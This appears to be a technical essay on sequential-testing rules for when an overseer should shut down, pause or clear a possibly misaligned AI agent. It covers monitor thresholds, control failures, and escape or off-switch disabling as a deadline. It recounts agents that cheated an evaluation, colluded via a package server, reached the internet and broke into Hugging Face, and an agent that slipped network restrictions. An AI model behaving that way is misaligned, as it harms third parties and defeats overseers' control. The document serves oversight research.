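Statisticians who design medical trials have noticed the same exchange between priors and costs. In *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design and evaluation of robustness*, the decision depends on how the ratio of the two error costs compares with the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence. Rescaling the costs by the prior probabilities removes the prior odds from the comparison. For the overseer, multiplying the prior odds by ten has the same effect on the required evidence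 as multiplying h by ten. This is why two rows of the table, one with h = 10 and the other with p = 10%, have nearly the same number of tasks, 146 and 143. (A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so it multiplies the prior odds by 11.)

A β of 5% has no justification in this setting. Watching an aligned agent incurs no loss, so the overseer gains nothing by clearing an agent, and a misaligned agent that it clears can do harm indefinitely.

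### Tests of power one

A test of power one is a statistical rule that is certain to stop if the null hypothesis is false but may run forever if it is true. "Power" is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, which here means the probability of shutting down a misaligned agent. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for P against its complement*, define such a test as one that stops with probability at most α under every distribution in the null hypothesis and with probability one under every distribution in the alternative.

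Herbert Robbins and his collaborators developed these tests from the late 1960s onwards, in papers including *Iterated Logarithm Inequalities* (1967) and Darling and Robbins's *Some Further Remarks on Inequalities for Sample Sums* (1968). Much of their work concerned the probability that a running sum ever crosses a given boundary, which an overseer needs in order to limit false shutdowns when monitoring has no fixed end. The one-sided SPRT that Castellano and colleagues used to discard unsafe machines is also a test of power one. They left the choice of α to the designer, and the threshold F × D1/h gives α = ph/((1−p)FD1).

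The limit on speed in step 3 of the derivation also applies to hypotheses much more general than two simple ones. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that the average number of observations needed by any test of power one is at least ln(1/α) divided by an information rate. When the null hypothesis contains many distributions, this rate is determined by the one hardest to distinguish from the true distribution. The one-sided SPRT attains the limit as α approaches zero. The proof assumes independent observations from a single distribution.

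An overseer does not always need to know in advance how strongly a misaligned agent differs from an aligned one. In *The Expected Sample Size of Some Tests of Power One*, Robbins and Siegmund (1974) compared their tests with ones that average the likelihood ratio over many possible alternatives. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Robbins and Siegmund's test of whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has a positive mean needs about (2/Δ²) ln(1/α) observations when the mean is Δ and α is very small, which is roughly what a test designed for that particular Δ would need. If α is fixed and Δ shrinks, the test needs more observations than this by a factor that grows extremely slowly, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that no test of power one can avoid this factor.

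No shutdown rule can make up for a monitor that can't distinguish aligned agents from misaligned ones. Ram and Ramdas prove that if the null hypothesis contains distributions arbitrarily close to the alternative, meaning that the information rate can be arbitrarily near zero, then a test that stops with probability at most α under the null also stops with probability at most α under that alternative. So if the monitor can't distinguish some aligned agents from the misaligned one, a rule that shuts down at most 1% of any kind of aligned agent will shut down the misaligned one at most 1% of the time, however long monitoring continues.

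These results take α as given. *The Shape of Bayes Tests of Power One* (Lerche, 1986) instead derives the best stopping rule from costs and a prior. Lerche studied Brownian motion with an unknown drift, where the cost of observation per unit of time depends on the drift. He found that it is approximately optimal to stop when the posterior probability of the null hypothesis becomes too small. The overseer's rule has the same form, since high odds of misalignment mean a small posterior probability that the agent is aligned.

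Lerche's chapter *An optimal property of the repeated significance test* (1986) gives an exact result for testing whether the drift θ of a Brownian motion is positive or negative. It assumes a loss of cθ² per unit of time, where c is a constant, and the best rule stops when the posterior probability of either hypothesis is too small. Evidence about the drift also accumulates in proportion to θ², so the loss per nat of evidence is the same whatever the drift.

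The overseer's problem would be easier if each agent's harm were proportional to the evidence it supplied. For example, one kind of misaligned agent might raise flags on 5% of its tasks and another on 3%. The second kind supplies about 0.013 nats per task, roughly a third as much as the first. If it also does a third as much harm, both do 24 units of harm per nat and the overseer can use the threshold of 41 to 1 for both. But nothing guarantees this proportion. If the second agent hides its behavior better and does just as much harm per task as the first, its threshold falls to about 13 to 1, and it still does about 545 units of harm before the shutdown. Lai (1997), in *On Optimal Stopping Problems in Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, derives relatively simple tests for a general class of loss functions and priors. These tests replace L with its average over the possible alternatives or with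 its value for the alternative that fits the data best. The method can therefore handle several kinds of misalignment, provided that someone can describe them.

Reviews may also have a fixed cost, in which case the overseer should not check after every task. Bartroff's tests of power one examine the evidence in batches. When the cost of a review is low enough to allow several, the first batch is large but deliberately kept too small to reach the boundary in most cases, and later batches shrink as the accumulated evidence approaches the boundary. This limits both reviews and unnecessary observations. Batches of constant size, which are common in clinical trials, do worse when a review costs much more than an observation.

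### When F and h are hard to measure

The loss from shutting down an aligned agent, F, and the harm a misaligned agent would do per task, h, enter the shutdown rule only through their ratio, F/h. Nobody can say precisely how large either one is, but the overseer only has to estimate how many tasks by a misaligned agent would be as bad as losing an aligned one.

A rough estimate of the ratio is often enough. A tenfold error changes the required evidence by 2.3 nats, which takes about 56 tasks to accumulate if the agent is misaligned. The effect on the expected loss depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the true ratio is 1,000, as in the running example, but the overseer uses a wrong one.

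| Ratio F/h the overseer uses | Odds at shutdown | Increase in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 72% |
| 500 | 21 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 41 | none |
| 2,000 | 83 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 413 | 15% |

Setting the threshold wrong by a factor of two hardly matters. An error of a factor of ten matters more, and it is worse to set the threshold too low than too high, contrary to the intuition that shutting down early is safer when in doubt. If the overseer demands a tenth of the right likelihood ratio, it shuts down ten times as many aligned agents, whereas demanding ten times the right ratio adds only 56 tasks of harm for each misaligned agent. This argument assumes that h is a steady rate. A single catastrophic task among those 56 could outweigh the benefit of waiting.

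An overseer who chooses a confidence level for shutdown without estimating F and h is still implicitly choosing a ratio of F to h. With this monitor, shutting down at a 90% probability of misalignment is the best rule if losing an aligned agent is as bad as 218 tasks by a misaligned one. Waiting for 99% makes sense only if the loss is as bad as about 2,400 tasks. If an overseer finds one of these numbers absurd, that is evidence against the corresponding threshold, even if the overseer can't measure F or h.

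## When testing a safe agent is costly too

An overseer can rely on a single shutdown threshold only if watching an aligned agent causes no loss. If the watching loss w is above zero, an overseer who never stops watching loses w on every task an aligned agent does. At some point the overseer does better to clear the agent and risk M, the loss from letting a misaligned agent run unwatched. In the examples below, M is 20,000, the harm a misaligned agent would do in 20,000 tasks at h = 1.

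### Three choices in one equation

Let π be the current probability that the agent is misaligned, and let V(π) be the expected loss from now on if the overseer makes the best choice now and after every later task. Then

V(π) = min{ (1−π)F, πM, πh + (1−π)w + E[V(π′)] }

The first two terms are the expected losses from shutting the agent down and from clearing it. The third is the expected loss from watching, which is πh + (1−π)w from the next task plus E[V(π′)] from everything afterwards. Here π′ is the updated probability of misalignment, and E averages over the possible results of the task. In the running example, the monitor raises a flag with probability 0.05π + 0.01(1−π).

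This is a Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. QuantEcon notes that Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick anticipated his methods in 1949 by solving sequential decision problems backwards from the end.

### Why two thresholds are still enough

The proof for Wald's test requires every observation to cost the same. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026), a survey of methods for comparing two versions of a product, gives a short proof without that requirement.

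A fixed plan specifies when to stop watching the agent and what to do then. If the agent is misaligned, the plan's expected loss is h times the expected number of tasks, plus M times the chance of clearing the agent. If the agent is aligned, the expected loss is w times the expected number of tasks, plus F times the chance of shutting the agent down. The plan's overall expected loss is the average of these two losses with weights π and 1−π. Since neither loss depends on π, the average is a straight line in π. V(π) is the height of the lowest such line at each value of π, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave.

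Shutting down at once and clearing at once are both plans of this kind, so V is never above either of their lines. Because V is also concave, the values of π where it touches a given line form a single interval. The shutdown line meets V at π = 1, where both are zero, so shutting down is best from some cut-off up to π = 1. For the same reason, clearing is best from π = 0 up to a lower cut-off. Watching can be worthwhile only between the two cut-offs, so the rule is again an SPRT.

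The proof works when h and w differ because these values only change the height and slope of the lines. Schultzberg and Frånberg require the expected loss from each action to be a straight-line function of π, which is true of any loss that depends only on which hypothesis is correct. A fine for shutting down an agent whose estimated probability of misalignment was below 50% would not meet this requirement, because it would depend on the overseer's confidence.

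Other results support the same conclusion. Novikov (2008), in *Optimal sequential multiple hypothesis tests*, shows how to find the best test when the goal is to minimise a weighted average of its expected lengths under different hypotheses. The overseer's running loss has this form, with weights proportional to ph for a misaligned agent and (1−p)w for an aligned one. His method also allows dependent observations, although two fixed thresholds may then not be enough. In a related problem, an observer tries to detect a change that happens at an unknown time, and the running loss is proportional to the probability that it has already happened. *Multi-dimensional sequential testing and detection* (2020) describes the value function for this problem as concave too, with a single threshold for raising the alarm.

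The overseer may not know a misaligned agent's exact flag rate. Ekström and Wang (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Composite Hypothesis Testing in Discrete Time*, allow any prior over an unknown rate and test whether the rate exceeds a given level. The value function remains concave, so there are still two cut-offs at each step, but they can move as observations accumulate. This result assumes the same cost for every observation, so it doesn't cover agents whose harm varies with their flag rate.

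### Working backwards by hand

If the overseer must decide within a fixed number of tasks, they can solve the equation backwards from the deadline. An example uses w = 1, h = 1, F = 1,000, M = 20,000 and a prior of 1%.

With no tasks left, the overseer should clear the agent if π is below F/(F + M), which is 1/21 or 4.76%, and shut it down otherwise. At a prior of 1%, clearing has an expected loss of 200.

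Suppose the overseer can run one task before deciding, at a loss of 1 whether or not the agent is aligned. With probability 1.04%, the monitor raises a flag and π rises to 4.81%. This is just above the cut-off, so the overseer shuts the agent down at an expected loss of 952. If there is no flag, π falls to 0.96% and the overseer clears the agent at an expected loss of 192. The overall expected loss, including the task, is 200.9, which is slightly worse than clearing the agent without running the task.

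With two tasks allowed, the overseer can watch once more after a flag instead of deciding immediately. This reduces the expected loss at that point from 952 to 924, and the total expected loss to 200.6. The total is 200.2 with three tasks and 199.9 with four, which is the first point at which watching is better than clearing. Without a deadline, the best rule has an expected loss of about 106. An overseer who looked only one task ahead would clear the agent immediately and have an expected loss nearly twice as high. A single task is rarely informative enough to justify watching it, but the option to continue after a flag can be valuable.

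A computer can carry out the same recursion for every value of π. QuantEcon divides the range from 0 to 1 into 200 points, starts with a guess of zero for the expected loss from continuing, and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. No pass lowers the values, and they can't exceed a known limit, so they converge. For the continuous-time version, Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2018) prove in *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion* that the boundaries with a deadline approach those without one as the deadline moves later.

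### When to clear an agent

Wald's approximations give a simple approximate formula for the clearance threshold that mirrors the shutdown threshold. No published work on AI agents appears to state this formula.

Suppose the overseer raises the odds of alignment required for clearance by 1%. An aligned agent gains D0 nats per task on average, so it stays under watch for another 0.01/D0 tasks, with an added loss of 0.01 × w/D0. In return, the overseer clears about 1% fewer misaligned agents, each of which would have caused a loss of M. At the boundary, the two effects balance when the probability of alignment times w/D0 equals the probability of misalignment times M. The overseer should therefore clear the agent when the odds of alignment reach

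M × D0 / w

In the running example with w = 1, this is 20,000 × 0.0247, or odds of about 495 to 1. An agent with a 1% prior probability of being unsafe starts at 99 to 1, so about 39 clean tasks in a row are enough to clear it.

Under this rule, the overseer watches an aligned agent for about 64 tasks on average and clears about a fifth of misaligned agents. Only 1% of agents are misaligned, so false clearances contribute about 40 units to the expected loss of 106 per agent, while watching aligned agents contributes about 64. An overseer who insisted on clearing only 5% of misaligned agents would be acting as if M were about 80,000.

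With w = 5, the clearance threshold falls to about 99 to 1. An agent with a 1% prior already meets that threshold, so the overseer should clear it almost at once. An agent with a 2% prior would need about 17 clean tasks. If the overseer finds it unacceptable to clear an agent without testing it, they should check whether M is too low or look for a cheaper way to watch the agent.

### When the simple thresholds fail

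The formula for clearance leaves out the possibility of shutdown, and the formula for shutdown, F × D1/h, leaves out the watching loss. Each formula works only if the other boundary hardly affects the decision.

Suppose an aligned agent has had an unlucky run of flags and is close to the shutdown threshold. If the overseer spares it, the agent must stay under watch until the evidence has fallen all the way to the clearance threshold. With w = 1, the boundaries are about 9.4 nats apart, so this takes about 381 tasks and loses 381 units. A mistaken shutdown loses 1,000 units, but it saves those 381, so its net loss is only about 619. The same reasoning applies at the other boundary, where clearing a misaligned agent saves the harm it would have done before the overseer caught it. If g is the distance between the boundaries in nats, the corrected thresholds are approximately

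- shutdown, odds of misalignment: (F − wg/D0) × D1/h
- clearance, odds of alignment: (M − hg/D1) × D0/w

The distance g depends on both thresholds, so one has to solve the two formulas together. This gives a shutdown threshold of about 26 to 1 for w = 1 and only 1.2 to 1 for w = 5. Overshoot lowers both values further. The table compares the simple formulas with numerical solutions of the Bellman equation, which include overshoot.

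| w | Clearance odds, simple formula | Clearance odds, solved | Shutdown odds, simple formula | Shutdown odds, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never clear | never clear | 41 | 24 |
| 1 | 495 | 480 | 41 | 15 |
| 5 | 99 | 97 | 41 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 12 | 20 | 41 | 0.05 |

The clearance formula is accurate at w = 1 and w = 5, but the shutdown formula is badly wrong at w = 5. The overseer should shut the agent down when the probability of misalignment reaches about 44%, but the formula gives a threshold of 97.6%, or odds of 41 to 1. Starting from those odds, clearing an aligned agent would take about 336 tasks, with a loss of about 1,680, which is more than the loss from shutting it down.

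At w = 40, both formulas fail because there is no longer any reason to watch the agent. QuantEcon shows that this happens when an observation costs more than the most it could reduce the expected loss from deciding immediately. That limit is 4.24 in its worked example. The same calculation for the running example gives a limit of about w = 40. Beyond that, the overseer should immediately clear any agent with π below 4.76% and shut down the rest.

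The simple formulas therefore work only if the thresholds are well above 1, the watching loss between the boundaries, wg/D0, is small compared with F, and the harm between them, hg/D1, is small compared with M. If either of the simple ratios is near or below 1, the two boundaries are usually too close together for the approximation to work, and the overseer should solve the equation numerically. The boundaries affect each other even in ordinary problems. In QuantEcon's example, doubling the loss from wrongly accepting one hypothesis raises the cut-off for accepting it from 0.794 to 0.899 and the cut-off for accepting the other from 0.256 to 0.302.

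### Whether clearance should be final

In this model, an overseer who has cleared an agent has no reason to resume watching it. Without new evidence, π does not change, so the same equation gives the same answer. Only something outside the model can give a reason to resume, such as an incident report, an update to the agent, a more sensitive job that raises h, or a change in monitoring that lowers w. The overseer should then start from the probability at which it cleared the agent, adjusted for the news, not from the original prior.

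If the overseer expects such news, clearing an agent is less risky. M should then include only the harm a misaligned agent would do before something prompted another look, which may be much less than the harm over its whole working life. A smaller M lowers the clearance threshold.

In this model, it is better to review every task until reaching a decision, and then stop reviewing, than to keep watching but review only one task in ten. If w consists of review time, reviewing a tenth of the tasks divides both w and D0 by ten, so the clearance threshold M × D0/w doesn't change. Both approaches give the same error rates for the same review time, but a misaligned agent does ten times as much harm for each nat of evidence when only a tenth of its tasks are reviewed. This conclusion no longer holds if an agent can become misaligned after clearance.

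### Pauses and investigations

If the overseer can restart an agent after shutting it down, F includes only the work lost during the pause and the trouble of restarting it. Suppose this reduces F from 1,000 to 100. If watching an aligned agent loses nothing, the shutdown threshold falls from 97.6% to about 80%. With w = 1, it falls to about 2%, because continuing to watch an aligned agent until it is cleared could lose nearly as much as pausing it. A single early flag then justifies a pause, and the overseer would pause more than a quarter of aligned agents.

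Unless someone gathers new evidence during a pause, π is the same when the agent resumes, and the overseer faces the same decision again. The low value of F is therefore justified only if the overseer has some way to find out whether to restart the agent.

The Bellman equation can include an investigation as a fourth option. Suppose the investigation always gives the right answer and loses 200 units whether the agent is aligned or misaligned. If we set w = 1 and ignore overshoot, the overseer should pause the agent and investigate once the probability of misalignment reaches about 20%. Two early flags are enough to reach that level. Under the two-threshold rule, the overseer now clears the agent at low probabilities, watches it at somewhat higher ones and investigates above that. Shutting it down without an investigation would be better only above 80%, where (1−π)F is less than 200.

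Real investigations make mistakes. If this one wrongly condemned 5% of aligned agents and permanently released 5% of misaligned ones, its expected loss would be 250 for an aligned agent and 1,200 for a misaligned one. It would then never be worth using in this example, because the ordinary choice between watching, clearing and shutting down has a lower expected loss at every π. The main problem is the permanent release of misaligned agents, and an overseer could avoid much of that loss by putting released agents back under watch.

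### A dynamic programme for deciding when an agent should ask for help

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies a similar equation to language-model agents. A small, cheap model starts answering a query, and while it is writing, the system must decide whether to hand the query to a larger, more expensive model. After each step, the system updates b, the probability that the small model's finished answer would be correct, using signals such as how uncertain the small model is about its next word.

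Each step by the small model costs κ, a handover costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L (here a loss, not a likelihood ratio). The large model answers correctly with probability q. If V_t(b) is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, then before the final step

V_t(b) = min{ γ + (1−q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)] }

The best rule is to hand over when b falls below a threshold that depends on t. Shaikh proves this without using concavity. A higher b now makes a higher b later more likely, so the expected cost of continuing never rises with b, while the cost of a handover stays fixed. This proof doesn't work for the shutdown problem, where V is zero at both ends and higher in between.

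Shaikh tested the rule in a simulation of 40,000 queries with 40 steps each. The small model was right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. A rule that compared only handing over immediately with finishing the answer handed over 68% of queries and reached 93.4% accuracy at a cost of 0.129 per query. The dynamic programme handed over 40% and reached 96.0% at a cost of 0.111. Most of this gain came from waiting for evidence, since a constant threshold tuned by trial and error did almost as well, with 95.8% at the same cost. These rules also beat the large model alone, but Shaikh warns against reading anything into that, because the simulation assumes that the large model is equally reliable on easy and hard queries.

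He also ran an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters attempted 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the large one 80.9%. Handing over to the large model partway through reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than letting the small model finish before deciding. But the experiment used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the dynamic programme. It also covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks.

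Unlike in the shutdown decision, each step costs the same whether or not the small model will succeed, so nothing corresponds to the harm that only a misaligned agent does. A handover also has the same expected cost in both cases, whereas a shutdown loses F only if the agent is aligned. The answer ends after a fixed number of steps, and the system cannot stop checking early, so it has no equivalent of clearance.

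Shaikh's results on misleading signals are more directly relevant to an overseer. When he gave 30% of the queries that the simulated small model would get wrong the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of queries handed to the large model also fell, from 47% to 37%, although its help was needed just as often. A misaligned agent whose work looked normal to the monitor would affect the overseer's rule in the same way, because each task that looked clean would move the agent closer to clearance.

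## Harm that is rare, slow, delayed or irreversible

The shutdown threshold F × D1/h assumes that a misaligned agent does the same expected harm on every task, that the overseer sees each result immediately, and that the agent stops when told to. In practice, the harm may come all at once or too gradually to notice, and a stop order may take effect late or not at all.

### Rare catastrophes

Suppose a misaligned agent has a small chance λ of causing a catastrophic loss K on each task and otherwise does no harm. Its expected harm per task is then h = λK. If λ is 1 in 100,000 and K is 100,000, h is 1, as in the running example, and the shutdown threshold is still 41 to 1. A misaligned agent completes about 201 tasks before the overseer shuts it down, and the chance that it causes the loss of 100,000 in that time is 0.2%.

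Averaging losses is legitimate if the overseer wants the lowest expected loss. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) studies a tester whose actions have random costs. If the tester learns an action's cost only after seeing its result, the trade-off between total cost and errors is the same as if each action had a fixed cost equal to its average.

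Some overseers will regard one enormous loss as worse than many small ones with the same total. If such an overseer gives K ten times the weight, the threshold falls to 4.1 to 1, but the average monitoring period only falls from 201 tasks to 146, and the chance of a catastrophe before shutdown only falls from 0.20% to 0.15%. Restricting the agent's permissions so that λ is ten times smaller would reduce that chance much more, to about 0.02%.

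All these figures assume that a misaligned agent raises flags on 5% of its tasks before it causes a catastrophe. If there are no warning signs, the only evidence is that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. Each quiet task then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − λ, so a misaligned agent can only look safer until the catastrophe. The odds fall by 1% after 1,000 quiet tasks, and halving them takes about 69,000.

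The overseer therefore gains nothing by waiting, and the choice depends on the prior. In the running example, as with a useless monitor, stopping now is better only if more than 99,000 tasks remain. This threshold assumes that F is fixed. If F is just the value of the agent's remaining work, at f per task, the expected harm and F both grow in proportion to the number of tasks left, so that number doesn't affect the choice. The overseer should then stop the agent if ph exceeds (1−p)f. At a 1% prior, this means the agent should keep running if its work is worth more than about 0.01 units per task.

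The figure of 99,000 also assumes that a misaligned agent could cause one catastrophe after another. If the first one exposes it and the overseer then shuts it down, it can cause K only once, and the expected harm over T tasks is pK × (1 − (1−λ)^T). The average h no longer settles the matter:

| λ | K | h | Tasks left that justify stopping now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 | never justified |
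| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 104,000 |

In the first row, at a 1% prior, even a certain catastrophe would have an expected loss of only 500, less than the 990 from stopping the agent. When the average loss is the same, the rarer and larger catastrophe is the stronger reason to stop.

Estimating λ from experience is very hard. To be 95% confident that λ is below 1 in 100,000, an overseer would need to see about 300,000 tasks without a catastrophe, all carried out by agents known to be misaligned.

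### Slow harm

The harm a misaligned agent does before shutdown is roughly the number of nats of evidence the overseer needs times h/D1, the harm per nat. An agent that does less harm per task can do more in total if each task also gives the overseer less evidence.

For small departures from aligned behavior, D1 is roughly proportional to the square of the departure. Halving the departure makes each suspicious result about half as informative and also halves the excess of suspicious results over what an aligned agent would produce, so the evidence per task falls to about a quarter. If harm is proportional to the departure, the harm per task falls only by half, and the harm done per nat of evidence doubles.

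The running example roughly follows this pattern. Suppose a second misaligned agent does a quarter as much harm per task as the first and raises flags on 2% of tasks instead of 5%. Its excess over the aligned rate of 1% is then also a quarter as large, but D1 falls by more than a factor of ten, from 0.0413 to 0.0039. The first agent does about 24 units of harm per nat of evidence, and the second does about 64. The table extends the comparison, again with evidence treated as continuous and the best threshold chosen separately for each agent.

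| Flag rate if misaligned | h | Harm per nat | Odds at shutdown | Average tasks before shutdown | Harm before shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 24 | 41 | 201 | 201 |
| 3% | 0.5 | 38 | 26 | 598 | 299 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 64 | 16 | 1,877 | 469 |
| 1.5% | 0.125 | 114 | 8.8 | 6,180 | 773 |

The overseer should shut down the slower agents on weaker evidence, but they still do more harm than the faster ones. However, the agent with the 2% flag rate takes about 800 tasks to do as much harm as the fastest agent does before its shutdown, so an agent on a short assignment can't do much damage this way.

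The table also assumes that the overseer knows how often the agent raises flags. If the test is designed for a 5% flag rate but the agent raises flags on only 2% of tasks, the log-likelihood ratio for misalignment falls by about 0.008 nats per task on average, so the agent looks more aligned the longer it works. With the 41-to-1 threshold, the overseer would shut down at most about 11% of such agents, however long the test ran.

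### Late evidence and late stops

Suppose the agent completes another s tasks after the overseer orders it to stop. If it is misaligned, it does an extra hs units of harm. That amount is the same whether the order comes early or late, so it doesn't change the threshold. With s = 50, the overseer in the running example should still wait for odds of 41 to 1, and a misaligned agent does about 251 units of harm instead of 201.

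If every result arrives s tasks late, the same odds, calculated from the results seen so far, still justify a shutdown. An overseer who sees the result of task 100 when the agent has just finished task 150 cannot undo the last 50 tasks. The choice is still between stopping and letting the agent do one more task in return for one more result.

Either kind of lag affects whether the overseer should start the agent at all. For an agent with a 50% prior and a lag of 1,000 tasks, refusing to start it has an expected loss of 500. Starting it has an expected loss of about 557, of which 500 comes from the lag, so the overseer should not start it. Without the lag, starting and monitoring it would be well worthwhile.

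Late evidence changes the threshold when the delay also reduces the evidence per task or makes it arrive in batches. If reviewers only ever read a fifth of the agent's tasks, D1 falls to a fifth of its value, the threshold drops from 41 to about 8, and a misaligned agent does about 810 units of harm. If the overseer instead receives a complete report after every 100 tasks, the best cut-off, allowing for overshoot, falls from 24:1 to about 8:1. An overseer who waits after one report accepts up to 100 more units of harm before the next.

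Designers of medical trials face the same difficulty because they usually examine results at intervals. Leifer and Slud (2002) use a loss function that penalizes correct but late decisions, and they let the time until the next examination depend on all the data so far. An overseer could likewise ask for the next report sooner when the last one looked bad.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

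In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and some looked for ways to cheat. They worked together through Artifactory, a server meant only to supply them with software packages. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

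| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through Artifactory; around this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access and message-board activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI takes Artifactory offline |
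| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild their message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents are responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs |
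| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining workloads of the model family mainly responsible |

The evidence from the 19 July alert came eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended, so stopping the agents faster at that point could not have helped Hugging Face. It could still have helped OpenAI, because the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters that same day. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

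The evidence on 27 June came in time to act on. Two weeks before the intrusion, the responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call decided against stopping the run. Stopping a run would have lost little, so the threshold for doing so should have been low. In the running example, if F is only 5, the overseer should stop the run at odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a 17% chance of misalignment. Some people who needed the responders' information also didn't get it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

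The account of who knew what in June comes from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the decision of 27 June and the response after 19 July. Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board during that period.

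OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behavior while investigating the incident. The estimate also does not cover how often the monitors would have raised false alarms, and an earlier alert would have helped only if the staff had acted on it.

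### From the alert to the stop

OpenAI now pages researchers and security engineers when a monitor detects dangerous behavior. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was the reverse, and the run continued because nobody had found a reason to stop it. Pausing by default also makes sense under the threshold rule, since a pause loses much less than a permanent shutdown. The watching loss w is not zero, because monitoring uses compute even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI puts this at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power that runs the models) being monitored.

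A second incident, in September 2026, shows that an agent can be stopped late even when the evidence arrives promptly. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how an agent in a training run used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a reviewer acknowledged it about 3 minutes after that. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were unsure whether the monitor should have ended it automatically.

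OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room to enforce stop orders. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI aims to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the model stops producing output.

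In its technical report, Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about 160 an hour, so the agents would take about two actions during a 35-second delay, 80 in 30 minutes and 400 in two and a half hours. These counts are only a rough measure of s, because some actions do far more harm than others.

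The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor gives the order, so Control Room would not have shortened the two weeks between the 27 June alert and the intrusion. It also cuts off the model but does not necessarily end the process around it, so code that an agent has already launched might keep running. According to CIOL, OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system's performance and no figures on how many false alerts have stopped a job.

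### When the overseer may lose the power to stop

A misaligned agent might copy itself elsewhere or disable the off switch. An overseer who expects this faces a deadline at an unknown time, after which more evidence will not help.

In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu analyse a general version of the problem. A tester must choose between two hypotheses and incurs a constant penalty for each observation. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice and at least 0.5 for missing the deadline, so guessing is never worse than letting the deadline pass. The tester knows the deadline's probability distribution but not its date. The deadline does not depend on the observations, and the chance that it will arrive soon, given that it has not yet arrived, never decreases over time.

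Under these conditions the best rule still has two boundaries, and the range of probabilities between them, where the tester continues, never widens over time. Suppose two testers hold the same beliefs, but one reached them a step later. The later tester faces a deadline that is at least as urgent, and so loses at least as much by waiting. A level of uncertainty that is not worth resolving at one step is therefore not worth resolving at any later step.

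In simulations, Frazier and Yu used observations that were positive 45% of the time under one hypothesis and 55% under the other, with an average deadline of 40 steps. The boundaries converged as the deadline approached, and they converged earlier when the deadline was less predictable, because the danger was spread over more of the preceding steps. Raising the penalty for missing the deadline also made them converge earlier, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty.

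The paper also claims that the boundaries must eventually meet if the deadline is certain to arrive. This is true of a fixed deadline but not in general. If the chance of the deadline arriving is the same at every step, a tester with given beliefs faces the same problem at step 1,000 as at step 1, so the boundaries don't move.

The overseer can treat a constant chance of escape like a rare catastrophe. Suppose a misaligned agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping on each task, and would then do 20,000 units of harm. This adds 20 to h and lowers the shutdown threshold from 41:1 odds of misalignment to about 2:1. Even with the lower threshold, about 12% of misaligned agents would escape before the overseer shut them down. If the chance of escape rises to 1 in 200, perhaps because the agent has gained new permissions, the threshold falls to roughly 0.4:1, and an agent that reaches it should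 be shut down even though it is probably aligned.

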